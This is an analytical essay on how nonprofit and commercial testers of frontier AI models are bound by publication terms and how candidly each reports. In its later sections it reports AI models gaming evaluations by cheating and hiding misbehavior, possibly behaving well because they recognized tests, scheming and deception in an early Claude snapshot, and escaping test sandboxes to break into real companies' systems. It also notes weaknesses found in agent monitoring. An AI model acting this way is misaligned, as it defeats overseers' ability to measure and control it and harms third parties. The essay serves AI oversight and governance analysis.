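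The two dependencies probably affect different parts of the work. A nonprofit that fears losing access may ask for less, accept a narrower scope or avoid a dispute over a document, but it has no particular reason to want the model to sell. Accenture does, so its conflict could affect its verdict more directly, especially when customers are likely to read it. METR is therefore better placed than Accenture to judge publicly whether Claude is safe. Accenture's conflict matters less, and its experience more, in private tests of how Claude behaves in a client's systems.

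A tester can avoid commercial ties by forgoing sales, as METR has from the start. But it can't secure access on its own. A developer would have to commit to a fixed period of access that it couldn't cut short over a finding, or a law would have to require access.

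## Who decides what a tester may publish

A developer that gives a tester access usually also gets some say over what the tester publishes afterwards. From least to most free for the tester, the possible terms are:

1. The tester reports only to the developer, and the public gets no findings.
2. The developer writes its own summary of the findings, usually for a system card.
3. The tester writes a report, but can publish it only if the developer approves the text.
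4. The tester publishes its own report after the developer has checked it for confidential facts. The developer can remove those facts but can't stop the report.
5. The tester publishes without showing the developer the text first.

One test can fall under several of these terms. For example, OpenAI summarized METR's work on GPT-5 in the model's system card, and METR published its own report.

The biggest difference is whether the developer must approve a tester's report or may only remove confidential facts from it. If its approval is required, the developer can keep the report from the public just by not answering. Otherwise, it has to identify the confidential facts, and the tester can publish the rest.

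Nonprofits sometimes accept the most restrictive terms. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights or showing Google the questions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides approved the code before the encrypted questions and weights entered a secure enclave at Google. AVERI alone decrypted and graded its results, then gave Google a confidential report. Neither published a safety score for Gemini. The exercise seems to have been largely a trial of the method, so a private report was a reasonable choice. But the public learned nothing about how the model did, even though the test was strongly protected against interference.

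A tester needs no permission to write about a model that anyone can download. METR labels each of its risk assessments either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 22 it had listed by September 2026, only three had no company involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. To study unreleased models or what happens inside a company, METR has to agree terms with the developer.

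### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organizations that test its models before release. It calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular tester's contract may differ.

The excerpts call the tester the "Supplier" and whatever it produces "Supplier Work Product". By default, all of this work is OpenAI's confidential information, as are facts about OpenAI's business and technology and the terms of the agreement itself. The tester must keep this information in strict confidence and may use it only to perform its services for OpenAI. It therefore can't decide on its own to publish test results, even if it designed and scored the test itself.

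A separate research clause restores some of this freedom by letting the tester use its work for research, education and academic publication. Depending on the contract, the tester either keeps this right or receives it from OpenAI under a license, which suggests that OpenAI sometimes owns the work. The right comes with three conditions.

First, the use can't be commercial, which matters more to a company than to a nonprofit. A security firm couldn't, for instance, sell its results to a bank considering buying the model. On a strict reading, even a research post that helped the firm win customers might be commercial, but OpenAI doesn't seem to read the condition that way, since it let Irregular publish a report on GPT-5.

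Second, the tester can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. This condition is very broad because it covers everything a tester discovers by using a non-public model. A model counts as non-public if it hasn't been released by the date the tester wants to publish, so a finding may become less restricted when OpenAI releases the model. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots". Testers often work on an early checkpoint that the public never gets, and a finding about that checkpoint would stay confidential after the launch.

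Third, OpenAI has to review the text and approve it in writing before the tester publishes. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those grounds or set a deadline for the review. If OpenAI rejected a report because of its tone, the tester could point to OpenAI's stated policy but would apparently have no contractual right to publish.

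Another excerpt uses "Researcher" instead of "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different contract. It lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. This permission expressly excludes results from other versions. Most information stops being confidential two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

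Suppose a tester finds in March that, in 10% of attempts, an unreleased model gives real help with growing a dangerous virus. OpenAI adds a filter and releases the model in April. The table shows what the tester could say if its contract contained all the published terms.

| What the tester wants to say | Does it need OpenAI's approval? |
|---|---|
| "We have serious concerns about the next model" (in March) | Yes, because the concerns rest on confidential results |
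| "The version we tested in March helped in 10% of attempts" (in April) | Yes, because OpenAI never released that version |
| "The released model helped in 1% of attempts" | No, if the tester ran a separate, non-commercial test on the public version |
| "The system card leaves out our worst result" | Yes, because the result is still confidential |
| "The evidence printed in the system card is weak" | Probably not, if the criticism uses only public information |
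| "The March version helped in 10% of attempts" (more than two years later) | No, if the result isn't a trade secret and the publication is non-commercial |

The tester has the most freedom to report problems that other people could find themselves. It needs permission to reveal how dangerous the model was without the filter, or that OpenAI had known about the problem. Outsiders couldn't discover either fact by testing the released model, and after two years the model will usually be out of date.

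The tester may also disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The published excerpts contain no exception for a tester that wants to warn a regulator on its own initiative.

OpenAI has approved several reports under its review policy. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the cuts to one of them, METR's GPT-5 report, in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist", and context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI six days before publication. He said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the review was reasonable for a report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. This is decent evidence that OpenAI used its review power sparingly with a well-known tester. But outsiders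 would probably not know if OpenAI had ever refused to approve a report.

### What developers told a survey in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, asked developers which publication terms applied to their outside testers. Respondents could tick several options, from letting testers publish freely after release to keeping the findings internal.

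OpenAI's answer closely matches its contract excerpts. It said that evaluators could publish without approval if they tested the released model independently, but that results from before release fell under a non-disclosure agreement or needed prior approval. OpenAI also had the final say over which parts of a tester's report went into a system card. When it wrote the summary itself, it showed the text to the tester before release, so the tester could object but not require a change.

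Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, ticked more generous options, including an advance commitment to reproduce an independent report in full. But it also ticked an option under which the company publishes a report after possible redactions, and didn't explain which testers got which terms. Zhipu wrote that it "intend[ed] to share" its model with independent organizations that it preferred not to name. Its answers may therefore describe a plan, and it named no tester who could confirm them.

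xAI had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question, so it had no terms to report. Among these three companies, only OpenAI gave an answer that outsiders could compare with both named testers and contract language.

### What METR lets developers remove

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, used a different arrangement. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information such as how the companies themselves used those models. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to a METR announcement reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says the companies had no editorial control.

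This is close to a check limited to confidential facts, but a company can still affect how convincing a report is by choosing which evidence to release. Suppose METR has two internal documents, one showing that a company's monitoring caught a misbehaving agent and the other showing that it missed one. If the company approves only the first, METR can still write that the monitoring is unreliable, but readers will see only the evidence against that conclusion. They can't detect this imbalance unless the report marks what the company held back.

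The companies did let METR publish the unflattering conclusion that their internal agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge). The conclusion was about the companies as a group, which probably made it easier for each to accept than a finding about one company alone.

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR sometimes lets readers see the effect of its discussions with the developer. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR knew what the public would not see. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review then went through several revisions. For the February 2026 report, METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and told readers to rely on the original. A developer's comments can correct a tester's mistakes or persuade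 it to soften its wording, and publishing both versions lets readers judge which happened.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR says that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on specific redactions, and METR didn't examine whether the company was right to withhold this evidence.

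### How METR limits itself

A tester can soften its report even when the developer doesn't block anything, as happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood Research. The two nonprofits also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings.

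But they also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Few testers admit this, and the disclosure is the most direct evidence available that the need for cooperation affects what a nonprofit writes. Their motive wasn't necessarily selfish, because the public could end up knowing less if a harsh report led developers to investigate the next incident alone. Still, the report's wording partly depended on how developers might react, and readers can't tell how different it would otherwise have been.

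Under the confidentiality policy METR described in February 2026, its staff may also comment on a developer outside its reports, but only using public information. For example, they can say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. They should avoid blanket claims, such as that no developer is close to a certain capability, except in official communications. METR also warns that staff can reveal information just by confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model.

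These rules make sense for an organization that knows the secrets of several competitors, and METR would soon lose its access without them. But under them, a METR researcher who has seen something worrying at a company can't hint at it in an interview. If METR's staff don't criticize a developer in public, that doesn't mean they are satisfied with it.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Publication terms became more contentious in autumn 2026 because embedded evaluators would see far more than earlier testers had. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, while developers could protect sensitive information.

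Reuters reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said this was still true on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. The paper *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites this story as evidence that publication disputes already threaten the independence of embedded evaluation.

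The story relies on unnamed people, and both companies disputed parts of it. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately characterize "all" of its discussions, which leaves open that the account was right about some of them. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

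OpenAI's reply describes a looser rule than its contract excerpts and its 2025 survey answer, both of which required prior approval. The company may have changed its policy, or it may have different policies for embedded evaluators and ordinary pre-release tests. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. If confidential information includes the tester's own findings, as in OpenAI's excerpts, a right to redact it can amount to a right to approve most of the report.

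In their public letter, which by then had more than 200 signatures from researchers, evaluators called for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. According to Reuters, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. Private interviews matter because employees will probably say less about a problem when a manager is listening.

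The next day, Anthropic announced three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level.
- At the second, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- At the third, evaluators get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second level. Only METR is at this level.

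Anthropic can require METR to make redactions only in narrow categories that the two have defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026). This gives Anthropic a reason not to abuse the categories. If it removed an embarrassing but harmless paragraph, METR could say the redaction was unjustified, and readers might suspect something worse than what the paragraph contained.

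METR's published work since then suggests that these terms have some effect in practice. It released one review of Anthropic's August risk report five days after the announcement and another on 5 November, in which it partly disagreed with the company. SecureBio is in a weaker position because it needs permission to publish. Anthropic listed freedom to publish without prior restrictions as one of four conditions that evaluators of frontier models should meet, so by the company's own criteria SecureBio isn't yet fully qualified.

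### Protecting secrets without a veto

Developers have good reasons to see a report before the public does. A detailed account of how to get past a safeguard could help attackers, and information about how a company trains its models could help competitors. Testers also make mistakes, especially when they have had only a few days to learn a company's systems. Charnock and colleagues add a less sympathetic reason: developers may worry about evaluators uncovering improprieties that create legal or reputational risks.

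A developer doesn't need a veto over a tester's report to get factual errors corrected. It can send corrections and more evidence by a fixed date, and the tester can decide what to change. If they still disagree, the developer can publish a reply. Without a deadline, a developer could delay a critical report until after a launch, when fewer people would care about it.

Security is harder, because a tester may not realize that a harmless-looking detail would help an attacker. The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise, rather than the developer, could make the final decision about what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any material disagreement. This would add some delay, and both sides would have to trust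 the reviewer with the dangerous details.

Trade secrets cause the most trouble, since the same fact can be valuable to a competitor and relevant to safety. A person who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions. For example, Anthropic considers the amount of computing power behind a model commercially sensitive, but a tester may need that figure to judge how much more capable the next model could be. The tester could publish its conclusion and a rough range for the computing power, which would probably be enough for most readers.

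Controlling what evaluators take away with them can also provide much of the protection for trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take offsite, and imposing a waiting period before they move to a competitor. Anthropic already keeps METR's team there separate from the rest of METR, so even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les faire taire*. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture from the team by default because evaluators may work for other companies too, though it says it will generally try to share this information when there is a strong enough reason.

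One form of supervision under discussion in October was to have the developer's employees observe embedded evaluators as they worked. This might stop leaks, but the developer would learn which problems the evaluators were looking into before they had finished, and it could make private conversations with staff difficult.

Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and indicate whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. These terms would protect security and trade secrets about as well as a veto does, but they wouldn't protect a developer's reputation, so a developer that gets them and still insists on a veto is probably trying to protect its reputation.

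The best argument for a veto is that without one, a developer may show an evaluator less. This risk is real when the two have never worked together, which makes Anthropic's right to approve reports from new evaluators easier to defend. But by the same reasoning, the right should end once an evaluator has shown that it can keep secrets. Anthropic has said only that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review, even though SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report.

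### Whether contractors get worse terms

The public evidence doesn't show that developers set different publication terms for companies and nonprofits. OpenAI put reports by METR, Apollo Research (then still part of a nonprofit) and Irregular through the same review. In its survey answer, OpenAI distinguished between released and unreleased models but not between companies and nonprofits. Its contracts use the words "Supplier" and "Researcher", which might reflect separate terms for paid firms and for academics or nonprofits, but OpenAI doesn't say who signs which.

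Nonprofits have both the best and the worst known publication terms at Anthropic, since METR can publish without approval and SecureBio can't. Faculty, the contractor, has more limited rights than METR for now. When Anthropic announced the partnership with Accenture in September, it was still working out how Faculty would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, has said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic says the terms depend on how well it knows an evaluator, which would explain why Faculty and SecureBio both have more limited rights than METR. That explanation will be easier to judge once Faculty has completed a few assessments, because being new will no longer be a good reason for it to need approval.

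No commercial contractor is publicly known to have as much freedom to publish as METR has at Anthropic. This may be partly because contractors have less reason to ask for it. Technology companies typically bar their suppliers from sharing confidential information, and security firms are used to keeping their findings private. METR can turn down a project if it couldn't publish the findings, because its donors pay its staff either way. A contractor that did the same would lose the fee, and the developer could offer the work to a firm willing to keep its findings private.

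## What the two types have in fact reported

Contract terms show what a tester may publish, and its published work shows how much of that freedom it uses. Outsiders can look for four signs of candor:

- The tester states adverse findings plainly.
- It discloses the limits of its access and time.
- It says where it disagrees with the developer.
- It reports its own mistakes.

METR, a nonprofit, and Irregular, a contractor, have both published enough to compare. Both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, so some of the differences between their reports can't be due to the model or the developer.

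### Adverse findings

METR (2026) published its results on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It had tried to estimate the model's time horizon (the task length it manages half the time), but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR counted the cheating:

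| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It could have published only the first, which came from its usual method and was the least alarming. Publishing all three showed readers that its best-known measure barely worked on this model.

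METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

METR also reported that the model sometimes concealed its misbehavior. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. But METR added that it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Each point is reasonable, but together they make it hard to tell what behavior would have alarmed METR, and a skeptical reader could find METR's interpretation generous to OpenAI.

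Irregular described the model's abilities just as plainly in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which covers three sets of hacking tests. The model solved 19 of 197 challenges that involved breaking into current, real software and hardware. It also solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, and all 22 shorter tasks of medium or high difficulty at least once. Irregular wrote that the model had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including a database server and several current phones, and that the previous model, GPT-5.5, had also found the most severe of these flaws.

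These results are bad news for safety, but OpenAI may not have minded them much, because skill at finding flaws is also a selling point. METR's finding that the model cheats and hides its misbehavior has no such commercial appeal.

Irregular's earlier posts contained less. In August 2025, Irregular described GPT-5 in a few paragraphs and gave no scores. It wrote that the model planned better than its predecessors but sometimes found the right path and then failed to follow it. For details, it referred readers to four pages of OpenAI's system card. Irregular also relied on Anthropic's system card for a full description of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. In both cases, the developer published and controlled the fuller account.

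By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular was publishing detailed results itself. Its *Model Evaluation* had reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of the long scenarios, so readers could also follow the increase in risk.

### Limits of access and time

METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR said that both sides informally understood the review to be only for confidentiality, and that it hadn't changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also listed the model versions it had used and the information OpenAI had provided.

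Irregular disclosed that it had tested the model without the safeguards OpenAI uses in the public version, so its results didn't directly measure how much harm people could do with that version. It thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security, but didn't say how long the tests took or whether OpenAI had paid for them or approved the report.

OpenAI's review policy probably applied to both reports, but only METR's report mentioned it. This difference between the two testers is the hardest to explain by the kind of test they ran, since a security firm can disclose a contract term as easily as a nonprofit can.

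Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which explains what had gone wrong in its tests, later put the typical turnaround at 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations or more. This figure would have been useful in Irregular's earlier reports, because a model that fails during a three-day test might succeed if the testers had longer to improve their methods.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain much more about what METR couldn't check. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that silently reduced a dangerous capability. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it managed to interview only one. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the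 new model, or publish Anthropic's answers.

During that review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR published this exchange even though it showed that Anthropic's first answer had been unreliable.

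By March 2026, METR was reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disclosed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could veto the whole review. METR had also rephrased one passage to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from the previous model's. METR said none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

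### Disagreement with the developer

METR grades its objections to a risk report as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection threatens the report's main conclusion. It raised no critical objections in October 2025 or March 2026, but it did object to important parts of Anthropic's reasoning.

In 2025, METR thought Claude Opus 4 could be reasoning about harmful goals "instinctively", without writing its thoughts down where Anthropic would see them. In March 2026, METR had two major disagreements with Anthropic. It thought Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in some tests because it recognized them as tests. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do by itself, since the company relied mainly on a small survey of its employees. METR marked itself as "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be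 able to hide harmful goals from its tests.

In its May review of the section on automated research, METR repeated its criticism of survey evidence. But in all three reviews it agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, though in March it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR may have agreed because the risk was in fact low, or because it finds it easier to criticize a developer's reasoning than to reject its conclusion. These reviews don't show which explanation is right, because METR never had to tell the public that a model already on sale was too dangerous.

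METR has become more open about objections it drops. In an earlier draft of its 2025 review, METR raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Readers of that review can't see every issue METR dropped, or tell whether Anthropic had fixed each problem or persuaded METR to drop it. In March 2026, METR published its reviews of both the original report and Anthropic's revision, and listed every issue it had removed, including two significant ones.

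Apollo Research went further than METR. In 2025, while still a nonprofit, it tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, so both organizations deserve some credit for informing the public. Anthropic released a later version, which probably made the advice less awkward to publish. The episode would be stronger evidence of both organizations' candor if Apollo had objected to the final version and Anthropic had published that too.

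Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol contain no disagreement with OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that the firm avoids criticizing its clients, because OpenAI had asked Irregular to measure what the models could do, while Anthropic had given METR a long written argument and asked for comments. A tester that counts successful attacks has fewer chances to disagree with the developer than one that reviews the developer's reasoning.

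### METR's correction of its time horizons

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. It fits a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

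METR's software included an extra term that penalized high values of β, which made all the curves too flat. A very capable model still succeeds at many of the longest tasks, so its curve reaches 50% near the end of the range of task lengths, where there is little data. Flattening the curve pushes that point further out and makes the model look more capable than it is. METR fixed the mistake on 3 March, and the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

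On 20 March, METR (2026) explained the mistake and examined other choices that could have affected the results. It found several weaknesses:

- Other reasonable curves would reduce recent models' time horizons by up to 35%.
- Leaving out tasks that were publicly available would cut the figure for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7.
- If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have performed better.

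The last result reflects especially badly on METR's method, and outsiders might not have noticed it. METR also pointed out that its confidence intervals were already very wide and included most reasonable alternatives.

METR had disclosed other weaknesses earlier. In January, METR (2026) noted that it had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It also publishes its analysis code and data, which critics have used against it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving, and credits METR for providing the information behind this criticism. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR was less open about how small and biased its sample of human test-takers was.

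The correction made recent models look less capable, so any wish to please donors who are worried about AI would have been a reason not to publish it. But publishing it did METR little damage, because the mistake had harmed nobody and the new figures were still impressive. On 31 August, METR made a more awkward disclosure, reporting two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Because METR keeps several developers' secrets, it had good reason to dislike publishing this news, though it may also have wanted to reassure the developers.

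### The incidents in Irregular's tests

Irregular had to account for a much more serious failure. In 2026, models it was testing got onto the internet and broke into real companies' systems. In most cases, the models mistook these systems for part of a simulation. The earliest known cases date from April, but nobody involved noticed until late July.

Anthropic discovered the problem. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the order of events:

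- **23 July:** Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day.
- **24 July:** It identified all three incidents.
- **27 July:** It informed Irregular and contacted the affected organizations, though it had not yet managed to reach one of them.
- **30 July:** It published its account.

According to OpenAI (2026), published on 4 August, Irregular told the company on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved in a related incident. Irregular had therefore warned another client within two days of hearing from Anthropic. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into a company during a test run by Irregular.

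Irregular published its own account later in August, after the public had already learned of the incidents from the developers. It said it had waited for its customers out of respect for their processes. A contractor bound by client confidentiality may have had little choice, so the delay alone doesn't show a lack of candor.

In its post, Irregular admitted that it had unintentionally left internet access open in some tests. It had also invented a company name for one test without noticing that a real website used it. Irregular blamed "human oversight", promised better checks and estimated that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It didn't say how many incidents there had been or when they happened, and it discussed only one scenario in detail.

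Irregular also argued that the developers' later disclosures concerned the same issue, which came from a single test scenario. Anthropic, however, had described three incidents in three different scenarios. The three might share a cause, but someone who read only Irregular's post could easily think that less had happened.

Security experts criticized the post. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular had not dated its improvements or named anyone responsible for them. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the post was unsigned and gave few details about the fixes. The Record also reported that Irregular hadn't said whether the affected third parties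 knew what had happened, but the post says Irregular made sure they did.

Anthropic gave a much fuller account, with dates, the number of runs and a description of each incident. It accepted part of the blame, because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open and neither had checked the test logs closely enough. It also partly defended its models, stressing that the newest one had stopped once it identified its target as real and listing several ways in which OpenAI's Hugging Face incident differed. Still, the public learned most of what it knows about Irregular's failure from Irregular's clients. If they had kept quiet, Irregular might have been unable to say anything.

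UK AISI shows that a tester can disclose more. Models went beyond the limits of its tests in July, and its security monitoring detected this on 28 July. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour and identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In early August it published a technical report that named the models, counted the incidents and gave the detection times. It also committed to an independent review. But UK AISI has no clients to lose, and it found that no harm had occurred, whereas models in Irregular's tests had broken into companies that might sue.

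METR's correction is a poor comparison for Irregular's failure because METR could explain a statistical mistake without worrying about lawsuits or customers' secrets. Nobody knows how METR would report an incident in which one of its tests damaged a real company.

### The reports side by side

The table compares the testers on the four signs, along with who wrote the published account and where to find the details.

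| | METR and Apollo (nonprofits) | Irregular (contractor) |
|---|---|---|
| **Adverse findings** | METR reported frequent cheating and concealment; Apollo reported frequent deception | Reported serious hacking abilities, with detailed results for GPT-5.6 Sol but no scores for GPT-5 |
| **Limits of access and time** | METR described its access, what it couldn't verify and the developer's power to block publication | Said that safeguards were off, but not how long it tested or who approved the text |
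| **Disagreement** | METR disputed Anthropic's evidence in three reviews but accepted each overall conclusion; Apollo advised against releasing an early snapshot | None in its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| **Own errors** | METR explained its statistical mistake and reported two security incidents | Described the incidents after its clients had, without a total |
| **Who wrote it and where the details are** | METR wrote its own full reviews; Anthropic published Apollo's advice in a system card | Wrote its own posts; the details on GPT-5 are in OpenAI's system card |

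The nonprofits do better on most rows, but this doesn't show that being a nonprofit made them more candid. The table includes only published work. Irregular may have told OpenAI privately about every limit and disagreement missing from its posts. Unpublished work could also change the nonprofits' record. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review in March 2026, and the review would then be missing from the table. The comparison therefore leaves out the cases where developers were least willing to tolerate criticism.

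The testers also did different jobs. Irregular measures hacking ability, and it can't safely publish every detail because attackers may still be able to exploit some of the flaws it finds. METR spends much of its time judging whether a developer's argument is convincing, which produces more disagreement. Comparing their reports on the same model removes some of these differences, but METR was still examining autonomy while Irregular examined cyberattacks. A fairer test would have both review the same risk report under the same contract.

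Developers' choice of tester could explain some of the gap too. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions, then released METR's review together with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). A company that wants public criticism will choose a tester known for giving it, so METR's frankness partly reflects what Anthropic asked for. In October 2026, METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. But OpenAI had invited them to look for weaknesses, so its choice of tester could help explain these findings too.

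Finally, the sample is tiny. METR's reports all reflect one organization's rules and habits, so they shouldn't count as independent examples of how nonprofits behave. Irregular is the only contractor in the comparison, and a large consultancy such as Faculty's owner or a contest platform such as Gray Swan may report differently. The pattern in the table would be much weaker if even one contractor published its contract terms and openly disputed a client's safety claim.

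## Why a developer might prefer one type over the other

Developers mostly cite competence when explaining their choice of testers. Their incentives suggest other motives, which they seldom mention and outsiders must infer from contracts and behavior.

### The reasons developers give

The Frontier Model Forum wants outside testers to have a rigorous method, knowledge of the risk they are testing for, and the security to protect what they learn. It also wants testers who apply their own methods to be independent, and testers who supplement the developer's staff to have specialist skills. The latter can provide extra capacity during busy periods. OpenAI asks for specialized expertise, rigor and stable funding. Neither says it prefers companies or nonprofits.

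Expertise varies more by subject than by type of organization. Brundage and colleagues describe a small field in which testers specialize, with Apollo Research working on deception and SecureBio on biology. Irregular, a company, specializes in cyberattacks, and METR, a nonprofit, in long autonomous tasks. In biology, OpenAI has drawn on both types. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's results on 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit, and on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy.

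Testers increasingly need methods suited to agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that an agent's score depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions. A tester with a weak harness or a small token budget will underestimate the model. When UK AISI raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

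Testers also have to recognize false successes. When METR excluded the successes GPT-5.4 achieved by cheating, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6. OpenAI's other examples of good practice include work by UK AISI and by Apollo, which was already a company by then. Irregular also has relevant experience from its long attack scenarios. This criterion therefore favors experienced testers of either type over a consultancy that is new to agents.

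Security became more urgent in the summer of 2026, after models in tests by Irregular and UK AISI reached real systems on the internet. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of risky tests and what it expects from testers on isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping. It also said it would keep working with both organizations. Because Irregular is a company and UK AISI is a public body, OpenAI had little reason to conclude that either type was safer.

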